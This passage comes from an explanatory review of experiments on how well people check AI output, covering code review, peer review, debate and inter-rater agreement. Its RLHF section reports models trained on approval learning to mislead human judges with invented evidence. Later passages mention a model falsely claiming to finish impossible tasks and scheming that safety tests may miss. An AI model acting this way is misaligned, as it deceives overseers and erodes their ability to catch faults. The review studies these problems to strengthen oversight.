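Asking people how thoroughly they checked works somewhat better. The average rating was 4.14 out of 5 for silent defects that people caught and 3.49 for those they missed. The rating was informative only relative to what the same person usually gave, so it would not help an employer compare two reviewers. People also gave the rating after the task, when anyone who had found a defect knew their checking had worked.

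A survey suggests that programmers often stop early in their ordinary work too. Of the 116 respondents in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. Those who more often accepted code because it looked right also reported subtle bugs more often (a strong correlation of 0.66). Both measures are self-reported, and people working on harder problems might have more bugs and less chance of reading everything.

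### What feedback changed

After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed people how their solutions had fared. In the second round, people fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They did some extra checking about as often as before (about 91% in the second round and 92% in the first). But the checks became better, with the share of cases with a task-specific check rising from 50% to 63%, though this change could be chance. When people had evidence of the defect, they recognised it in 19 of 20 cases, compared with 11 of 15 in the first round.

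The same people did nearly twice as well a few tasks later, so a fixed limit on their ability can't explain many of the first-round misses. The improvement also counts against fatigue as the main problem, at least in a session this short. But everyone received the feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the interface and this kind of task.

Feedback may also have worked by making people expect faults. One participant who had failed a task without realising it suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly afterwards. The suspicion was reasonable, because the agent's code was wrong in four of the six tasks. The experiments on rare targets suggest that the same feedback would help a reviewer less if their AI made a mistake once a month.

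Seeing an obvious failure did not have the same effect overall. People fixed 39% of silent defects before they had seen a visible failure and 40% afterwards. When Dissanayake and colleagues looked more closely at the order, they found that people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this is right, a single correct task is enough to make people relax. But the second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers treat it as no more than suggestive.

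### Is checking itself tiring?

Checking might tire reviewers even if they start fresh. Guangrui Fan, Dandan Liu and two colleagues studied this in an experiment for CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. According to *When Help Hurts*, the CHI 2026 map's review of their paper, 60 people worked on three Python tasks. The researchers compared working without AI to working with three kinds of assistant, which offered suggestions inline, in a chat or through structured prompts. All three used the same model, so any difference between them came from the interface.

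The assistants reduced people's workload, sped them up and made their programs more accurate, but stress and fatigue rose from task to task. The researchers built an index of "verification load" from signs of checking and repair: failures, the time before the code first compiled, how much code people rewrote, pauses, and switches between activities. The index accounted for part of the rise in stress and fatigue.

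That is some evidence that checking AI-written code is tiring. It is weaker evidence than the comparison between assistants, because people were not randomly assigned a high or low load. Tired programmers probably also pause more and make more failed attempts, so fatigue could raise the index as well as result from it. The long sessions of the English mammogram readers also suggest that feeling tired doesn't necessarily lead people to miss faults.

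Pauses in typing may be a good sign. In the experiment with silent defects, people spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it. They presumably spent some of that time waiting for the agent, but they probably spent some of it reading and thinking. A company that reduced pauses to lower the verification load could leave its programmers less time to find mistakes.

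*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased people's workload when they had to understand existing code. This held for short and long programs and for people with more and less experience. The proposed explanation is that readers still have to understand the code and must also compare the AI's account with their own understanding. An assistant that writes code takes over some of the work, which may be why Fan and colleagues found a lower workload. Reviewing is closer to reading code than to writing it, so an assistant is unlikely to reduce reviewers' workload in the same way.

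### A single line to check

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, the much smaller job of judging assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's output. If people can check these lines reliably, they may not have to read the whole program. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a description and an assertion that an older OpenAI model had written. About half the assertions were wrong.

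The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the wrong ones. By the formulas used earlier, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.6 and their criterion about 0.3. They needed too much evidence before objecting, but poor sensitivity was the larger problem. With the same sensitivity and no bias toward accepting or rejecting, they would have judged about 62% of each kind correctly. For every 100 assertions of each kind, they would have caught 13 more wrong ones but also rejected 12 more correct ones, so telling them to be suspicious would not have helped much.

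One function returned the numbers that two lists had in common, without repeats. The wrong assertion didn't remove duplicates from the first list, so it would have rejected a correct answer whenever a shared number appeared twice in that list. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion realised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

Ten more programmers judged five assertions each while thinking aloud. They did best when they could compare the assertion with the description clause by clause, for example when the assertion left out a requirement. The faulty assertion about shared numbers appears to cover every requirement, and a reader has to work through an example to see that its clauses are combined incorrectly. Processing limits are a plausible reason for missing this fault, since the reader has to keep track of two lists and an answer at once.

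Nobody in this study had to repair anything, so the times don't include repair work, as they did in the agent experiment. Programmers took 123 seconds on average when they correctly rejected a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. This difference doesn't show that slower reading catches more errors, because some of the extra 26 seconds may have come after the programmers noticed the fault. When those who thought aloud worked through an example on which the assertion failed, they were usually confirming a suspicion they already had.

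As in the agent experiment, confidence did not indicate accuracy, averaging about 4 out of 5 whether people were right or wrong. AI-written comments explaining the assertions did not improve accuracy overall. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions led to worse judgements than complete comments, and made people more confident than having no comment.

More experienced programmers were no more accurate, unlike in the agent experiment. Perhaps experience added little because the functions were so short, whereas deciding what to test in a larger task and fixing the code require more knowledge. Or the relationship with experience in the agent experiment, which was smaller, may be partly luck.

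Kaufman and colleagues suggest that programmers may defer to AI-written statements, or that disproving a statement takes more thought than confirming it. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because no participants judged the same statements believing that a person had written them.

This result suggests that reviewing short specifications may not be a safe replacement for reviewing code. Some of the mistakes in these assertions resemble the special case overlooked in the first Riemann statement. Other mathematicians caught that mistake, but a programmer who spends two minutes alone with an assertion is less likely to catch a similar one.

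### Errors planted in medical papers

Reviewers of research papers often spend hours on each one, and many are experts in the subject, but they still miss most planted errors. In a 2008 experiment, Sara Schroter and colleagues altered three papers on medical trials and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that each paper contained nine major and five minor errors, and that between 418 and 522 reviewers read each one. On average, they reported about three of the nine major errors, or slightly fewer. The number varied widely between reviewers, so some must have found several errors that others missed.

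These reviewers had the altered text in front of them and no proposed verdict to defer to. Expertise, time and incentives remain likely causes. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* points out that most people review papers without training or reward. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, adds that much of the work falls to graduate students and other early-career researchers, who are already overburdened. One large AI conference received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before.

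Reviewers may have noticed some of the errors they did not report. A reviewer who finds three major errors already has good grounds to reject the paper and may see no point in listing six more. This is efficient when a journal only wants a decision, but it works poorly for checking an AI's work that somebody intends to repair and use, because the unreported errors will remain.

The *BMJ* experiment also tested training. According to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, reviewers who worked through a self-taught package found more errors and rejected more papers, but this benefit did not seem to last. Reviewers who attended a workshop did not improve significantly. All the papers contained serious errors, so the study can't show whether training helped reviewers to recognise errors or only made them more willing to object.

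*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined the evidence from 22 randomised trials and found little sign that training or checklists improved reviews. Adding a reviewer with statistical expertise worked better in two trials, both at the same journal. That would make sense if spotting many of the missed errors required knowledge that a short course cannot supply.

In October 2026, Brian and colleagues planted errors in clinical-trial reports to compare human reviewers with AI models, and the models found more. In a Russian article titled *Large language models detected methodological errors in clinical studies better than people*, Gomenyuk (2026) reports that the best result was 99%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

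If an AI finds an error in a document that a person has read and missed, the document contained the evidence needed to find it, so missing information does not explain the miss. The exception is a trial that had already been published, because the model might have memorized the original version and detected the changed number that way. The AI's success doesn't show whether the person lacked knowledge, time or a reason to make the effort, because a model processes every line equally thoroughly, however dull the paper is, and may also have more statistical knowledge than the reviewer.

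### AI reviewers against paid experts

Comparing AI with people who have good reasons to be careful can help narrow this down. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used 134 reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a service that Harvard University set up to give academics comments on their drafts. The service chooses expert reviewers, pays them well and tells them that good reviews may lead to more work. It also asks them to read the entire paper and comment throughout, so they have less reason to stop at the first serious flaw. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

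Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers. In one version of the test, it had the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools. The human reviewers could consult supplementary files that the model did not have. In a second version, the model had a special prompt and could search the web.

GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the reviews and preferred the AI's on every criterion, by wide margins. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that former journal editors, who compared a sample of the pairs without knowing which review was which, also preferred the AI's review in the large majority of cases. The AI's reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews.

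These results make poor pay a less convincing explanation for the gap between people and AI. Effort could still explain some of it, because a well-paid reviewer may decide that two careful pages are enough. King and Worthington planted no errors, so the results don't show how many faults anyone missed, and a review could win by being clearer or covering more topics. They also did not measure whether the papers improved after review.

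Earlier comparisons of AI and human reviewers had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human ones on five of seven criteria.

The computational biologist Heng Li objects to the newer studies as well. In *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026), he argues that a model is a poor judge of another model's review because AIs think alike. King and Worthington tried to allow for part of this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. That addresses a preference for how the AI writes, but two models could still share views about which problems matter. Li also objects that the editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or a reviewer would, and so could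 not judge the scientific depth of the comments.

Authors have read their own papers closely, and their opinions of AI reviews are more mixed. Li describes one study in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. In a much larger study, at the conference with 29,000 submissions, authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones. But they also complained that the AI reviews showed weak judgement about the big picture, were nitpicky and were too long. Li concedes that authors may be biased towards whichever review would mean less work for them.

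Li also thinks that finding errors planted in trial reports has little in common with ordinary review in the life sciences, where the main question is often whether the work is interesting or convincing. That is a good objection to using Brian and colleagues' results to justify replacing journal reviewers. It matters much less for human oversight of AI, because finding errors is a large part of an overseer's job.

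Li's complaint about length is more relevant. He has seen an AI review with more than 30 points, and notes that journals normally require authors to answer every one. No study has tested how AI reviews affect that process. An overseer who used an AI to look for faults would have a similar problem, since a model that raises enough objections will catch most planted errors but still waste much of the overseer's time. The low rate of incorrect claims in King and Worthington's study is better evidence of whether an AI would help an overseer than the editors' preferences are. But correct claims can still be trivial, so someone still has to decide which ones matter.

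## Experiments that give reviewers more information, expertise or help

Giving reviewers something they lacked tests for a bottleneck more directly than planting a fault and working out afterwards why they missed it. But it is hard to supply only one thing. An expert's argument about a text, for example, gives the reviewer quotations, an interpretation and perhaps a reason for suspicion.

### Knowledge that a web search doesn't supply

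In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions designed so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a directory of AI tests, experts with PhDs answered 65% correctly, while skilled non-experts answered 34%, even with web access. Guessing would score 25%, since each question has four options. The non-experts reportedly spent more than half an hour on each question.

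This is the clearest case of a limit that remained even when people had ample time and open access to information. The non-experts could look up almost any fact, had no proposed answer to defer to, and spent long enough on each question to suggest that they were trying. They still beat guessing by only 9 percentage points, while the experts beat it by 40. The non-experts presumably lacked the background to know which facts mattered and how to combine them.

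The writers went looking for such questions, so the result shows that some exist but doesn't show how common they are. Non-experts might also do better at reviewing a worked solution than at producing one.

AI models now do much better than either group. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) reports scores on a subset of 198 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads with 95.45%, while GPT-3.5, a model from the early days of ChatGPT, gets 31%. Vals AI no longer tests new models on these questions because scores are so close to the maximum.

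The human and AI figures are not quite comparable. Artificial Analysis reports 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts as scores on the Diamond subset, but Vals AI defines Diamond as the questions that expert validators answered correctly and that at most one in three non-experts did. Experts should have scored far more than 65% on such questions, and non-experts could not have averaged 34%, so the human figures probably come from a wider set.

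Even so, the scores suggest that hiring experts is no longer a simple remedy. Suppose an expert who gets 65 of 100 questions right reviews an AI that gets 95 right, and overrules it whenever they disagree. The expert would replace at least 30 correct answers with wrong ones and fix at most five errors. To be useful, the expert has to find flaws in the AI's reasoning rather than overrule it just because their answers differ.

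### Hiding the story from the judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a way for people to supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a person judges which is right. Debate should work if telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one.

To test this, researchers need judges who know less than the debaters, and questions with known answers. They mostly use QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Usually, only the debaters read the story.

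These experiments test the effect of missing information, though researchers often describe the gap as one of expertise. The judge has the necessary skill and could close the gap by reading the text for half an hour. People with the text and no time limit get about 89% of the hard questions right.

Two early experiments let people see the story. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 online workers could see it for only 90 seconds. In some tasks they had only the story, while in others they also saw short passages that hired writers had chosen to support each answer, either alone or with the writers' arguments. The passages raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. Adding the arguments did not raise it further.

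People without a time limit scored much higher, which suggests that half an hour would have helped the workers a great deal. Accuracy was almost the same whether pilot workers had 60 or 120 seconds, and the typical worker in the main experiment finished in about a minute. But this doesn't show that time was unimportant, because nobody can read 5,000 words in two minutes.

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) then added counter-arguments, gave judges five minutes and kept only the better half of the judges from a pilot. Judges did no better with the arguments than without them. The researchers also changed the payoffs so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Wrong answers fell from 17–21% to under 14%, but correct answers also fell, because judges demanded more evidence before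 answering.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues hid the story from the judges and recruited skilled human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debaters and advisers could show the judges short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine.

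In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with AI debaters and 21 human judges. They made the debaters more persuasive by generating 16 versions of each argument and using the one another model rated most convincing.

| Experiment | Access to the story | Help | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 90 seconds | None | 63–70% |
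| | 90 seconds | Selected passages | 72–74% |
| | 90 seconds | Passages and arguments | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 5 minutes | Selected passages | 75% |
| | 5 minutes | Passages, arguments and replies | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | Quotations only | One human adviser | 74% |
| | Quotations only | Two human debaters | 84% |
| | Quotations only | One AI adviser (GPT-4) | 80% |
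| | Quotations only | Two AI debaters (GPT-4) | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | None | None | 60% |
| | Quotations only | One AI adviser | 78% |
| | Quotations only | Two AI debaters | 88% |

(The two-round figures are for the original payoffs, under which judges abstained on about 7% of questions.)

The most likely explanation for the pattern is that debate helped by showing judges the relevant part of the story. Arguments didn't help judges who already had the story and some well-chosen passages, but judges who had neither gained a lot, even from one adviser who was wrong half the time. In Khan's experiment, one adviser raised accuracy by 18 points and two debaters raised it by 28. The judges of Michael's human debates saw only about 3.5% of the story on average. But the comparison is rough because the experiments also differed in their judges, their time limits and whether the debaters could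 respond to the judge.

An opponent helps because a dishonest adviser can leave out the evidence that matters. Michael and colleagues reviewed about 25 human debates and about 25 human consultancies in which the judge was wrong. In 52% of these consultancies, the judge never managed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. This did not happen in the debates.

The remaining mistakes in debates had other causes. In 38% of them the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25% the judge stopped after a single round. Stopping early may partly reflect incentives, since each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score. In 46%, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. (A mistake could have several causes.)

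Judges overlooked a clear argument in about 5% or 6% of both debates and consultancies. Overlooked arguments featured in a larger share of mistakes in debates than in consultancies, where the share was 20%, because judges made fewer mistakes in debates. Debate eased the shortage of information but did not make judges more attentive.

Unlike the human debates, GPT-4's debates were no better than its consultancies. Michael and colleagues think this is because GPT-4 offered few useful quotations, often repeated itself, and was bad at lying. Debate did help with Khan's stronger AI debaters. The gap between human debate and consultancy may also partly reflect timing, because Michael's group added the consultancies months after the debates began.

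Khan and colleagues found that judges were just as accurate when they only read a transcript as when they could question the debaters. This partly answers one of UK AISI's open questions, whether people can more easily tell if an AI is right when they can query it.

The judges could tell fairly well when they were right, unlike the programmers who reviewed code and assertions. In Khan's non-interactive debates, judges were at least 75% confident in their answers to 65% of the questions, and 94% of those answers were right. An employer could therefore accept the confident judgements and send the rest to someone with time to read the source.

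These successes depend on quotations that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. UK AISI describes earlier OpenAI studies in which dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or complicated arguments whose flaws were hard to find. A few lines of text can settle many questions about a short story but are less likely to show whether a large program is safe.

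### Judges who already have an opinion

People who review real work often already have a view about it, unlike judges of a made-up story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessing disputed factual claims were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, and both human and AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy. The 70.1% figure alone doesn't show how much the debate contributed, because some judges would have been right without it.

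Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people online and chose ten scientific and technological topics that few of them would know well. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Participants chose between two more specific statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had no text that was hidden from the participants.

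Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate group but fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, among people who questioned a single AI adviser.

Some of the 16-point gain is probably luck. The debate group began well below the other groups, which all started at about 50%, and people who are partly guessing tend to drift back towards 50% when they answer again. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before a discussion. Across all three groups combined, accuracy rose from about 48% to about 59%, which is probably a better estimate of the gain. The main debate group and the consultancy group finished nine points apart, but each had fewer than 100 people, so that difference could be chance.

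Even 59% is far below the 84% and 88% in the experiments with hidden stories. Carro's debaters supplied facts that the judges didn't know, but the judges had no verified quotations and had to decide whom to believe. A few minutes with a search engine might have helped more, since whether supersonic airliners ever flew is easy to look up. A group that could search the web would have shown whether debate adds anything to looking up the answer.

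Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Carro and colleagues got better results by combining separate judgements into a group vote. The group's answer was right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it, or 46% and 65% when more confident people's votes counted for more. Voting also takes less effort, because the reviewers don't have to meet.

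### Assistants that may be wrong

Consultancy gives some idea of how people use an unreliable AI assistant, although a single adviser who is wrong half the time is an extreme version of one. When GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer in Michael's experiment, judges followed its advice 13% of the time. When it argued for the right answer, they rejected its advice 26% of the time, so excessive suspicion caused more errors than excessive trust.

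Human advisers were much better at lying than GPT-4, and misled judges 40% of the time when they argued for the wrong answer. If they argued for each side equally often, judges must have accepted about 88% of their correct advice. By the usual formulas, judges' sensitivity (d′) was about 1.8 with GPT-4 and 1.4 with human advisers, and their criterion for objecting rose from about −0.2 to 0.5. Skilled advisers made people worse at spotting bad advice and less willing to object to it.

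The human advisers are probably the better guide to current AI, because models have become far more capable since GPT-4 came out in 2023. Khan and colleagues found a similar effect with AI judges. Making a lone adviser more persuasive made the judges less accurate, while making both sides of a debate more persuasive made them more accurate.

An assistant that joins a discussion may not help much either. In one of Carro's groups, 105 people read a debate and then discussed it with two AI models, each arguing for one of the answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% during the discussion, a gain that could be due to chance. Physicians gained about as little from access to GPT-4.

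An AI critic lists possible faults without recommending a verdict, which could help reviewers decide where to spend their time. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and a critic flags 90% of the faulty outputs and 10% of the sound ones. It raises 116 flags, 18 of them correct. If a reviewer spends 12 minutes on each flagged output and catches 86% of the real faults among them, as on the first curve in the time-budget model, the review takes about 23 hours and catches 15 or 16 faults. Spreading the same 23 hours evenly over all 1,000 outputs would catch about four.

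The critic in this example saves the reviewer time but doesn't make them more skilled, so it would do little for a reviewer who already had time to check everything. The reviewer will also miss the two faults the critic did not flag. If they trust the flags without checking, they will send back 98 sound outputs.

Researchers who test an assistant therefore need to distinguish better judgement from faster work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a trial with most of what this requires. Participants decided whether court cases met the legal requirements for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the defendant doesn't respond. One of the two groups had an AI assistant that flagged possible problems. Both groups saw the same case files, and the researchers had a correct answer for each requirement.

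Each participant had 10 minutes per case, and the software marked any requirement they had not decided as satisfied. A participant who ran out of time on a faulty case would therefore appear to have approved it. If the assistant made people faster, it would reduce these accidental approvals even if nobody's judgement improved. The researchers could separate the effect of speed from that of better judgement by comparing only the requirements that people had decided.

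### A dispute about whether training teaches AI to mislead

An AI's outputs can also become harder to review while the reviewer's time, skill and information stay the same. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human feedback has this effect. They trained small language models to answer questions about QuALITY stories and to write short programs. People then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

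Judges of the reading questions had the whole story, the model's answer and its argument, but only three minutes. Judges of the programs had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. All of them earned more for correct judgements.

An automated reward model replaced the human raters during training. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues tried one reward model that imitated people who had judged arguments about these stories, and another that imitated people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the model being trained earned a reward if its code passed the two simplest tests.

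| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

False approvals rose by 24.1 points on the reading questions with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on the programs, while the models' actual accuracy barely improved. In one of the three settings, the judges did worse than chance.

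Lower effort doesn't explain the change, since judges used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests. But that code was harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of them. On the reading questions, the trained model was better at inventing plausible evidence and kept to one line of argument, whereas the original model sometimes contradicted itself.

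Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, but doubt that this experiment shows it happening in ordinary training. When they examined the code, they found that the reward model was given the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the stories. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right, but had almost no information about whether the argument was right.

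The model being trained saw only the beginning of each story. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check these shortened stories, it judged that 86% to 88% did not contain enough to determine the answer. Without that information, a model can learn to argue persuasively for a guess but not to answer correctly. When Chandna's team repeated the original training, the model picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

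They then reran one of the three settings, the reading questions with the general reward. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But even with the shortened stories, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new model or the new instructions were enough to stop that decline.

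Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately hidden the story from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long article. They noted that popular training software also shortens texts, but agreed that leading AI companies might have the resources to avoid this. They had not told the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception, so they considered the effect on human judges unintended, though they accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

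The reply is somewhat convincing as a defence of the reward model. Khan's judges got 60% right without access to the story, and Parrish's workers got 63% to 70% right after 90 seconds with it. A rater in a hurry may not be much better informed than one who never sees the text. Both raters also resemble the evaluator in the formal result on partial views, who can reward only what is visible.

It is a weaker defence of shortening the story for the model being trained, because even a perfect rater could not have taught that model to answer questions about pages it had not seen. Chandna and colleagues restored the full story to both models at once, so their rerun can't show how much restoring it only to the rater would have helped.

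The critique does not overturn the human results. Chandna and colleagues ran no trial with human judges, so they did not test whether people would still approve so many wrong answers from a model trained their way. They also did not rerun the programming experiment, where the software had cut off about a third of the problems too, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there. Wen's experiment is therefore good evidence that people with three to ten minutes are easy to mislead once a model has learned to persuade, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such a model.

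It also doesn't show which limit held the judges back. The reading judges had the whole story, so they lacked time to find the evidence, and perhaps skill at testing an argument against it. Repeating the trial with half an hour per question would show how much of the problem was lack of time.

### Questions that no available evidence settles

In all these experiments, somebody knew the right answer, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* is about research where nobody does. In it, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute define "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" as those with no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their main example is deciding whether a new AI system is safe to deploy.

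Seeing how the system behaves when it could do serious harm would settle that decision, but nobody can safely run that test. Researchers must rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal. More time doesn't produce the missing evidence. Bowkis and colleagues expect that better training for judges, clearer interfaces and structured discussion would help, but not enough.

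Reviewers also have to combine many results that may share a weakness. Suppose ten studies look for signs of scheming in a model, and each would miss them half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss is about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and none would detect anything if it were false. The chance that all ten miss is about 10%, a hundred times higher. A reviewer could find no mistakes in any of the studies and still be far too confident.

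Debate does not yet solve this problem. It works best when a claim rests on a chain of logical steps, because the debaters can direct the judge to the one step they disagree about. But a safety assessment combines many uncertain judgements that depend on one another, and existing versions of debate have no satisfactory way to recombine them.

Human researchers face the same difficulty, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-written research will make it worse. Training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. AI systems also make mistakes that reviewers may not think to look for. For instance, an AI might name a file "scheming test", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

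This is an argument, not an experiment, and it doesn't establish how often such errors would go unnoticed. The paper acknowledges that many of the errors in current AI research are relatively easy to catch. For example, GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing impossible programming tasks 29% of the time. Scientists have recovered from widespread errors of judgement before, but it took decades of experiments for physicists to give up the idea that light travels through an invisible "aether". A mistaken decision to deploy a dangerous AI might not leave time for a correction.

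Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to study the problem. Researchers could use tasks that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard, then see which kinds of help close the gap. Or they could use finished research projects whose results were published after the AI's training cutoff. Both methods require a known answer, so researchers would still have to judge whether help that works in these tests also works on questions nobody has settled.

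## How far evaluators agree, and what disagreement shows

Often nobody knows which AI outputs are faulty, so researchers can't count the faults that reviewers miss. They can still have several people judge the same outputs and measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often evaluators give the same verdict on the same item. If a question has one right answer and two evaluators disagree, at least one of them is wrong, though they may also agree because they share a mistake. When there is no single right answer, evaluators may disagree because they want different things.

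### Agreement by luck

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high even when the raters are choosing at random. If two raters each pass a random 95% of outputs, they will both pass 90.25% and both fail 0.25%, so they will agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. If the two raters in the example agree on 92% of outputs, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.16. Each rater fails five of every 100 outputs, but they agree on only one of those failures. That should worry an employer who wants them to find rare faults, even though their overall agreement is high.

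In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked a language model's annotations and agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.067 because they marked nearly everything as correct. The paper treats an adjusted kappa of 0.853, which assumes 50% chance agreement, as the better measure. That figure only rescales the percentage agreement, so it doesn't show that the experts hardly agreed on which annotations were wrong.

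*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that review clinical evidence, supplements kappa with Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement when one verdict dominates. For the two raters in the example, AC1 would be 0.91. Both measures are valid, but kappa is more useful to someone looking for rare faults.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose a yes-or-no question has a right answer, and two raters each get it right with probability p. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

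agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 73% then implies that p is about 0.84. (A p of 0.16 fits equally well, so researchers also have to assume that the raters do better than guessing.)

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early paper on training language models from people's preferences, gives figures for a rough test of this formula. Hired labelers chose the better of two summaries. They agreed with each other 72% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Single labelers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. If everybody were independently right 83% or 84% of the time on every pair, the majority's figure would have been about 79%, so the formula is not far off.

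If raters instead all knew the right choice on the same 46% of pairs and guessed at random on the other 54%, they would also agree 73% of the time. But each would be right only 73% of the time, and a majority vote would be no more accurate, because the majority would still be right on only about half of the guessed pairs.

The arithmetic is the same when there is no right answer. If 84% of people prefer one summary in each pair and 16% prefer the other, two people chosen at random will agree 73% of the time, and a majority vote will identify the more popular summary. So we can't tell from agreement figures alone whether p measures accuracy or popularity.

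Shared blind spots cause a worse problem. Suppose every rater gets the same tenth of the items wrong, and raters agree on 70% of the rest. They agree on 73% overall, but each is right on only about 73% of items, instead of the 84% that this level of agreement would imply if their errors were independent. Adding raters would not correct the errors they all share.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

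In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate how accurate each rater is when nobody knows the right answers. Their original problem, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), was to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers. For pass-or-fail judgements, the method gives each rater two error rates, one for faulty items and one for sound items. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips labelled for boredom and engagement, sets out the steps:

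1. Use the raters' labels to guess the right label for each item.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the guesses to estimate that rater's error rates.
3. Guess the labels again, taking those error rates into account.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

It may seem surprising that this can work, but three raters' agreement rates contain a lot of information. Suppose raters A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If their errors are independent, and each rater is equally accurate on faulty and sound items, then for any two raters

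2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

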